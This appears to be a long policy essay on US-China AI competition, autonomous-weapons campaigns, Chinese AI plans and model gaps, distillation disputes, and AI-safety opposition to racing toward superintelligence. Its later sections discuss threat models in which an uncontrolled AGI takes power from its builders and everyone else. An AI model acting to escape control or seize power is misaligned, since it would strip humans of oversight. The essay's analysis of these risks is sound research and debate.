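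Acheson first argues that a soldier can feel pity, hesitate or refuse an order, which helps limit violence in war, while a program feels nothing and carries out its instructions. An autonomous weapon would select people by a "target profile", such as their body heat, shape or biometric data, and Acheson thinks this sorting reduces them to objects. One example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Acheson cites an investigation by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, in which a source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, essentially to check that it was a man. Lavender isn't strictly an autonomous weapon, since a person still approved each target, but Acheson objects to it because that approval had become a formality.

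The argument that governments go to war more often when they risk less rests on armed drones. Drone operators sit thousands of miles away and face no immediate retaliation, so a government can attack without risking its soldiers' lives. Acheson expects AI to lower the threshold for using force further, especially against opponents without similar weapons. This is plausible, but a drone strike can also replace a larger bombing raid or an invasion, and Acheson doesn't try to measure whether drones more often add attacks or replace larger ones. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that these weapons shift risk from the attacker to the people under attack.

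Many of those people live in poorer countries, which rarely develop the systems but are already battlegrounds for testing them. Gaza fits this description well, but Ukraine fits it less well because it builds and uses the weapons itself. Acheson also expects rich countries to turn the technology on their own poor through policing and border control. The military and border-security markets are closely connected. The American company Anduril, for example, began in 2017 with border-security contracts, moved on to attack drones, and is now building a $1 billion factory that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year.

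Acheson thinks profit drives much of this. Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into military technology start-ups between 2021 and 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company won about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022. These figures show that companies gain from military demand, but not that they created it. Acheson's example of Eric Schmidt is better evidence for that. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, campaigned for the US military to hire more engineers and adopt more software and AI, and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

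The submission criticises French, South Korean, Indian, British and Chinese programmes as well as American ones. It repeats a claim that China invested heavily in lethal autonomous weapons before other militaries did, and adds that China hopes to export them. Acheson also quotes an essay by the activist Koohan Paik-Mander whose title asks whether it matters who wins the race between China and the United States.

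Acheson calls governance "insufficient" because the developers have so much profit and power at stake. Google, for example, dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in early 2025. WILPF therefore asks governments to stop using AI in their armed forces and to seek a global prohibition. It asks engineers to refuse military work, and banks and pension funds not to finance it. It also wants fewer data centres and less use of AI overall, which is nearly the opposite of the plan to outbuild China.

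The submission does not explain how anyone would verify such a prohibition. An army could run the same language model on the same chips as an insurance company, and an inspector would struggle to tell what the model was being used for.

### What the wider coalition asks for

WILPF helped lead Stop Killer Robots from the beginning. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* lists it on the original steering committee with Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the group now called PAX and five others. WILPF, which opposes war itself, was working with human-rights groups and lawyers who mostly try to make war less cruel. They could agree on a treaty about one kind of weapon without agreeing about the rest of military AI.

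According to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, that treaty would ban systems that target people and any other autonomous weapon that doesn't allow meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, with limits on where and how long they operate. Under a treaty of this kind, an army could probably keep its automatic missile defences and could certainly use AI to order spare parts, whereas WILPF's prohibition would end both.

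The groups also give different kinds of reasons, some legal and some ethical. Lawyers often argue that a machine can't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, or weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain, as the laws of war require. Better technology might one day overcome these objections, but not the objection that no machine should ever make such decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) uses both kinds of reason, calling human control a legal necessity as well as an ethical imperative.

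The two can diverge in negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) shows. This briefing for diplomats supports the draft text from the Geneva talks as a basis for a treaty. But it criticizes the text for not banning weapons that target people, and warns that the growing focus on compliance with international law may draw attention away from human control.

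The coalition has moved somewhat closer to WILPF since it took up AI targeting tools in 2025. In February 2026 its campaigners attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, which brought governments together with companies, academics and civil society. The 2023 and 2024 summits had produced a "Call to Action" and a "Blueprint for Action", neither binding. Stop Killer Robots dismissed the third document in advance as "unenforceable guidelines" and called for laws on military AI. It said that protecting civilians must come before the "profit-driven interests" of arms developers and highly militarised states. This language is close to Acheson's, but the coalition asked for legal limits on military AI rather than its abolition.

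Governments disagree at least as widely. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that participants in UN talks on military AI in 2026 considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus.

WILPF opposes competition in any kind of military AI, but a government could sign the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants and still try to outdo China in missile defence or intelligence analysis. The coalition's leaders would not welcome this. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, writes in the coalition's annual report that states must reject a future in which "hegemonic powers dictate terms", and Amodei's "eternal 1991" could look very much like that to a country outside the entente.

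### Deterrence

Governments say they need some weapons to deter attacks. Suppose one side's drones can find and strike targets within seconds, while the other side has to wait for a person to approve each shot. The slower side might lose quickly, and a rival who knew this might be tempted to attack. The Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy" of 2014 relied on similar reasoning. Slijper and colleagues report that Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, said the aim was to put AI and autonomy into the military's networks to "strengthen conventional deterrence".

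Disarmament groups reply that speed makes deterrence fragile, because two automated forces might exchange fire before anyone understood what had caused the first shot. Quaranto cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decision-making tended towards aggressive escalation. War games are an uncertain guide to how real commanders would behave, but the worry about speed doesn't depend on them. Quaranto accepts that AI might help deter wars between great powers, but he doubts that an unrestrained race is a good way to get that benefit.

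These replies work well against a race in which both sides automate, but they are weaker as advice to a country that would be holding back alone, since its restraint might not slow its rival. Most of the coalition can answer that this is why it wants a treaty. WILPF has a harder time answering, because it also asks each state to give up military AI now. Its more basic disagreement with the deterrence argument is that it doesn't believe military strength keeps the peace.

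### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is a difficult case for the movement because it is defending itself against an invasion by a larger country. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can carry on by itself may still reach its target. American planners had this problem in mind years ago, when, as PAX describes, a Pentagon programme called CODE was developing software to let drones find and attack targets in contested airspace with little supervision. According to *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, both armies in Ukraine have now used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Ukrainians could reasonably ask why they should give up such weapons while Russia keeps them.

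Campaigners usually cite Ukraine as evidence of the danger. At the UN in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) named Ukraine and Gaza as places where weapons with worrying levels of autonomy were reportedly in use. Neither the REAIM statement nor the August 2026 briefing explains what a country under attack should do when its drones lose contact with their pilots.

However, the coalition's treaty might hurt Ukraine less than the objection implies. If a pilot picks out a tank and the drone flies the last kilometre alone, a person has chosen the target, so the drone is probably not an autonomous weapon as campaigners define it. A drone that searches a trench for people to kill would be illegal even if its signal were jammed. Drones that search for tanks by themselves would be disputed, and their legality would depend largely on the treaty's rules about area, time and supervision. WILPF's prohibition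 would rule out all of these drones if they used AI.

Fear of Russia hasn't turned all of its neighbours against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Finland moved to leave the landmine treaty, but in September 2025 it was one of 42 states that said they were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states were not among them.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

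Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, which don't affect machines. In 2018 the United States told the UN that autonomy and machine learning could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce the risk to civilians. If the US was right, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths, a terrible result for a humanitarian movement.

Acheson replies, in part, that a system that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its designer nor its operator can predict, for example in bad weather. To recognise that someone is surrendering, it might have to interpret a tone of voice or a gesture. Supporters of drones also promised precision, but the United States carried out "signature strikes", which attacked people because of their patterns of behaviour, often without knowing who they were. Acheson says these strikes caused thousands of civilian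 casualties.

Some of the technical evidence is already out of date. Acheson cites a government trial from 2024 in which AI summarised information worse than people did, and models have improved greatly since then. The submission is also inconsistent about the danger. Acheson warns of a "perfect killing machine" but also quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who thinks AI weapons are dangerous because AI is "a bit crap". Better engineering would reduce the danger McQuillan describes but increase the other.

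The objection from dignity applies whatever the error rate. But if machines killed fewer civilians, campaigners who relied on it would have to accept some extra deaths to keep humans making the decisions. They could respond that errors per attack are the wrong measure, because an army that finds it easier to attack may do so more often. If machines halved the civilian deaths per strike but armies carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Acheson doesn't estimate either number, so this possibility still needs to be investigated.

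### Would only democracies obey a ban?

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. They want responsible limits but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them, as Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* explains. The United States and China both declined to sign the 2026 REAIM declaration, even though it was not binding. The fear has some basis, because journalists and opposition parties in a democracy might expose a secret weapons programme, while an autocracy could more easily hide one. Autonomy also depends heavily on software, so a legal drone and an illegal one could look identical to an inspector.

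Stop Killer Robots answers that states that still value international law should go ahead without the others. Its briefing describes a way around the CCW's consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference follows if a majority of the parties, 65 states, agree. Human Rights Watch reported in September 2026 that 70 parties supported a move to negotiations. So there may be enough votes, but a government that supports negotiations in a speech might hesitate to force the issue against Washington and Moscow.

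A conference of willing states would solve the diplomatic problem but not the military one, because the countries investing most in these weapons could stay away. Campaigners hope that stigma will still affect those countries, as well as the people who finance the weapons. In 2025 the coalition and the fund manager Etica Funds launched a statement for investors who support a treaty. Campaigners also think waiting is dangerous. In the week before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians exposed to fast-moving military technology.

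Governments also don't divide neatly into democracies that want limits and autocracies that don't. Løvold recounts that the United States joined Russia in weakening the text at that conference. Pakistan, a nuclear power, was one of the 42 states ready to negotiate. But supporting a treaty is much easier than complying with one, so Pakistan's declaration is weak evidence of what its army would do in a war with India.

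### Export controls on chips

WILPF's submission, the REAIM statement and the August 2026 briefing from Stop Killer Robots do not mention export controls on AI chips, and the coalition appears to have published no position on them. This is probably because the coalition wants rules on how weapons select and attack targets, and a cheap drone doesn't need the expensive data-centre chips that the US government worries about. The coalition's silence is not evidence that it supports or opposes the controls.

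In July 2022, an opinion article in Common Dreams' *US China Policy* (2022) criticised the Biden administration's expansion of export controls on China as part of "a perilous arms race", three months before the administration introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips. Earlier that year, Win Without War, the Quincy Institute, CODEPINK and other groups had signed a letter, published by Common Dreams (2022), that opposed policies that would promote an arms race with China and asked for enforceable human-rights controls on American arms sales. These groups were therefore willing to restrict exports that might contribute to human-rights abuses. Keeping a rival behind is the reason for export controls that a movement against arms races would find hardest to accept.

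Quaranto is slightly more open to technology denial. He suggests that governments that aren't ready for a treaty could start with voluntary steps, including non-proliferation measures to keep AI capabilities away from "rogue actors". He doesn't mention chips, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on such safeguards, whereas Washington treats China as the danger in its chip controls.

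## Are the United States and China in one AI race or several?

The United States and China compete over AI in at least three ways. Companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, both militaries are trying to use AI, and both countries make drones that could become autonomous weapons. A contest counts as a race here if both sides want the same thing and each speeds up because of the other. By this definition, the two military contests look more like races than the AGI contest does, at least as far as the Chinese government is concerned.

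Whether there is one race or several matters because national-security hawks and disarmament advocates worry about different contests. The hawks' case for a US lead rests mostly on AGI, while disarmament advocates worry about weapons that don't need AI that advanced.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's most detailed AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with measures ranging from crop breeding to elder care. The cabinet wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials have since issued plans for particular sectors. The manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for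 1,000 benchmark enterprises. These goals are about how widely people use AI, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI, but only briefly. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. In one English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translator seems to have added "actively", since the Chinese sentence, as reproduced in a forum post called *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only "explore".

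Even "AGI" may be too strong a translation. Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), notes that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and refers more to what the system can be used for than to any likeness to human intelligence. The Chinese government's 2026 work report left the term out. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent.

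Experts disagree about how enthusiastic the plan is. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", whereas Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected the planners to bet heavily on AI. Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates AI from AGI, because Beijing can be in a hurry to spread AI through its economy without being in a hurry to build AGI. Martin Chorzempa, another of the DigiChina specialists, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He thinks the plan has a lot in common with the American AI Action Plan, including the idea that AI is crucial to strategic competition.

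A government can leave its intentions out of policy documents, so it also helps to look at what China has built. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The five-year plan does include feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and a national system for scheduling computing work. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that pooling computing power is meant to send work to underused data centres and so get more out of scarce chips. That is quite different from gathering chips in one place for an enormous training run, although a government that owned very large clusters could repurpose them.

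Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two pieces are not fully independent, but the official documents largely support them.

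### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The heads of the leading American companies have said the same, and if stated aims were enough to make a race, the Chinese and American companies would be in one together.

Chinese companies have far less money to spend on AI than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu makes the gap look wider, because larger Chinese companies spend much more. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres.

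Chips are scarce too. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company in that position has good reason to look for ways to get the same results with less computing power. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, thinks that a true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world.

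Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the real race to AGI is between American companies, with China as the justification. That was a fair description of spending in 2025, but it underrates the Chinese models that have appeared since.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models on public sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people can run and modify it. Raschka measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier,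 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was by then at 368.

The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which would make the lag at launch only 52 days. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi was briefly behind just one model, Claude Opus 5.5.

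Other measures give longer gaps:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months |

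The last two rows come from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, and the difference between them suggests that Chinese models may look closer to American ones on public tests than they are in practice. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which outsiders cannot measure.

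A three-month gap is much smaller than the one-to-two-year lead that Scott Alexander inferred from America's advantage in chips, and it would cover only half of the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind. If the United States really has about ten times as much computing power, Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by some other means.

### The dispute over distillation

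American officials think it is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model. The student learns some of the teacher's skills for much less than they cost to develop. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

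In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, often through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. They say Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew.

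The agencies were careless with some of the dates in the advisory. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither American model was on sale until after mid-2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, so the claim may be true of those, but it can't be true of the original R1, which came out in January 2025 and was the model that first alarmed Washington.

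The same week, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry did not deny that Chinese companies distil American models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), attributed China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation.

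The two governments mainly disagree about whether distillation is wrong and how much it explains the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In its report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people who know how Chinese developers work say it is one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Nobody has published an estimate that would settle how much distillation contributes.

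A Chinese company that depends on copying can follow its rivals closely but will struggle to overtake them, since it needs somebody ahead of it to copy. If Chinese engineers are doing most of the work themselves, they could take the lead. Either way, an American lead in chips does not necessarily bring an equal lead in models.

### AI in the Chinese and American armed forces

The five-year plan covers general AI in half a sentence but goes much further on military AI. In it, China promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces", along with ways to counter an enemy's. Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation in three steps. Mechanisation gives an army machines, "informatisation" connects them through networks, and "intelligentisation" uses AI to help direct and operate them. The defence publisher Janes interprets the plan as giving priority to the third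 step.

The plan is also meant to make it easier for the armed forces to adopt advanced civilian technology. This weakens one reassuring reading of the AI+ Initiative, because spreading AI through the civilian economy may still strengthen the military. If Chinese factories and logistics firms learn to use AI well, the army can use what they learn.

American commanders are preparing for this sort of war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that US forces must assume they "will be hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). The American and Chinese militaries want similar capabilities, and each has the other in mind.

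Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. He argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that scholars reserve the term for rivals whose military spending or forces are growing unusually fast, and that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Armies can buy or adapt much of the same technology, so the advantage goes to the one that finds the best uses for it and changes its training and organisation to suit. On this view, the United States and China are competing over the adoption of AI, as Britain and Germany did with tanks.

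The argument's claim about spending has held up less well than its claim about adoption. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The 2024 request was still only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's total request. For the 2026 financial year, however, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. The categories differ, since the later figure includes whole aircraft and boats, but the sums no longer look trivial.

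AI is hard for militaries to adopt however much a government spends. Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* and identifies eight bottlenecks the Pentagon must get past. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, so it can't easily find out which of its new systems would work in one.

Even with Scharre's distinction, the contest is dangerous. He worries that militaries afraid of falling behind will field systems before testing them properly, and PAX gave a very similar warning in 2019.

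### Drones and autonomous weapons

China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. Chinese companies, led by DJI, make most of the world's small civilian drones, and both armies in Ukraine have relied on Chinese parts. In a July 2025 memo, Pete Hegseth wrote that America's adversaries together produce millions of cheap drones a year. At a parade in Beijing that September, China displayed large combat drones, some designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. News reports in 2026 said Pentagon officials believed the United States was behind China in unmanned combat drones.

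That belief deserves some caution. Officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to think they are losing, and an aircraft on a parade float may be years from working in combat. But even a mistaken belief can drive a race, because the Pentagon will buy more drones in response and Chinese planners will see the purchases.

A country's drone count doesn't show how many autonomous weapons it has, because a person still flies most small military drones or chooses their targets. Whether a drone can select a target alone depends largely on its software. China could therefore have far more drones than the United States without any lead in autonomy. Neither government publishes the figures that would show whether this is the case.

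### What China would ban

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would have little effect. In a working paper for the CCW that year, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
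- They learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

In 2022, China used the same features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as opposed to "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time. A weapon would apparently need all five features to fall under the ban. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit outright a quadcopter that hunts down people who match a preset description, but under China's definition it would probably be acceptable if it had an off switch.

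Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, since it might attack their own troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of these weapons but not their development. This position lets Beijing side with the campaigners in public while its army builds almost any weapon it wants.

A kinder interpretation is that China has at least accepted the principle of a legal prohibition, which diplomats could try to widen. But its definition of what would be banned has hardly changed in the years since, while its plans for unmanned forces have become more ambitious.

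### Which contests are races?

The competition in military drones is the most convincing race of the three. Both governments want large unmanned forces, and American officials openly justify theirs by pointing to China. Whether the two are racing to remove humans from the decision to attack is less certain, because there is so little evidence about the software. In the wider contest over military AI, the two sides also fear each other as rivals in a race do, even if Scharre is right that skill in using the technology will matter more than money.

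Companies in both countries are competing hard to build AGI, but there is only weak evidence that the Chinese state has joined the race. The emphasis of its published plans is fairly clear, but what its leaders will want in two years is much harder to predict, and Rohit Krishnan warns that Beijing can redirect money very quickly. A large state-run training cluster, or a target for AGI in the government's annual work report, would be a good reason to revise this assessment.

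## Who in AI safety opposes racing, and how much do they share with disarmament groups?

Part of the AI safety community opposes racing to AGI altogether, partly because an American sprint might bring the Chinese government into a race if it has not already joined one. Like disarmament campaigners, they want governments to accept binding limits. But their main target is superintelligence, and many argue that a race would be bad for the United States itself.

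### The organisations and academics against racing

The Future of Life Institute, which has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, is one of the faction's largest organisations and its main link to the disarmament movement. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

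ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), its head, Andrea Miotti, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". PauseAI organises protests to halt development of the most powerful models. Both groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. This alliance looks more like a disarmament coalition than like the rest of AI safety, which usually tries to persuade officials and executives.

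The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent many years on the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky now thinks nobody will solve the problem in time and wants development to stop. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces one main strand of AI safety to Yudkowsky and the online community around him, and another to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. So the demand to stop comes from one of the field's founders as well as from newer protest groups.

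Several academics also oppose racing, among them Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps. The first camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members consider superintelligence inevitable, perhaps because of capitalism or China, and want their own company or country to build it first. The second camp doesn't want anyone to race, because superintelligence might escape control, entrench a tyranny or kill everyone.

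Tegmark's main evidence is two public statements. Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and many people who oppose racing signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In 2025 Tegmark invited the heads of the American frontier AI companies to sign the call to prohibit superintelligence, and none did.

He also thinks the racers tend to favour voluntary commitments, while their opponents want binding safety standards like those for medicines. That generalisation is less reliable, because Anthropic supports some domestic regulation, and Hendrycks and colleagues want neither a bid for American dominance nor a voluntary moratorium.

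*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark from a self-described pessimist about alignment, calls his division counterproductive. It argues that some people can work on an international agreement to stop the race while others try to make superintelligence safe in case no agreement comes. Even someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely can say in public that it would be good. The reply warns that demanding people choose sides could push sincere safety researchers closer to ambitious colleagues who have talked themselves into racing. It also estimates that far more money goes into making a race safe than into stopping one, so extra money might do more good if spent on an agreement.

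The two efforts can still conflict. If safety researchers believe they need the most capable models for their work, they have a reason to help a company stay at the frontier, and that puts pressure on its rivals to keep up.

Fewer people in AI safety may be committed to racing than Tegmark's division implies. In an informal online poll of effective altruists, about 60% wanted AGI never to be built or wanted a pause, either immediately or after some warning sign. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. However, the poll received just 39 votes, and large donors apparently didn't take part.

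### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark had set out his case against racing a year earlier in "The Hopium Wars", an essay also known as *The AGI Entente Delusion*. "Hopium" is a blend of "hope" and "opium". He wrote it in reply to Amodei's entente strategy, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the United States and its allies race, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will neglect safety.
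2. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. They can train a model not to say harmful things, but this doesn't show what goals it has.
3. A racing country will therefore probably build AGI before anyone can control it.
4. An uncontrolled AGI would take power from the country that built it as well as from everyone else.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. On this view, finishing before China has no value.

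Tegmark wants AI development to continue in the form of "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He would require developers to prove their systems safe before selling them and to get approval before building the riskiest ones. He would base these rules on those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, which require numerical estimates of the chance of failure. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine. The two could then press other countries to follow.

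### Replies to Tegmark

Readers of the essay pointed out that racing can be rational even if it is very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, give a numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. They will then build it, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than 20%.

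The decision changes if they think the chance of losing control is 30%, or if American restraint would cut the chance of China going ahead to 5%. Tegmark believes that control is very unlikely and that restraint would spread, but readers who doubt either belief can reach the opposite conclusion.

Some readers feared a permanent dictatorship more than a loss of control. Tegmark answered that even they shouldn't build a machine nobody can control. He said the two countries could instead develop powerful tools while nuclear weapons deterred each from attacking the other. His answer is good if control is nearly impossible, but weaker if it is only difficult.

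Others questioned Tegmark's concept of tool AI. He defines it as controllable, which doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular AI agent qualifies. A government could also enforce strict standards for commercial products while its military secretly built AGI. One reader expected that in about ten years, falling costs would make dangerous training runs possible on home computers, and that preventing them would require a frightening amount of surveillance.

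Tegmark's argument is also stronger against finishing the race than against leading it. If the leader would slow down before building something it couldn't control, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope, a lead could be valuable even in a suicide race.

### Would the winner be safe?

Katzke and Futerman try to show that racing is self-defeating without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They start from the assumptions of advocates of racing that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

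If so, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival, because it could cancel out their nuclear deterrents. Poor security would let China steal the technology and keep up, but good security might convince China that it had to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this problem if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time for safety.

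This argument may expect too much logic from governments. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a government would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely risky. An attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about miscalculation, because AI is harder to count than missiles and both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. The other two parts of their "triple risk" are that the United States could lose the race and that humanity could lose control of AI.

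Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind racing, that one country's AI could overpower every rival, also implies a greater risk of losing control of that AI. It would probably have to improve so suddenly that nobody could catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to adapt their methods of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a safety test that finds a dangerous model is of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

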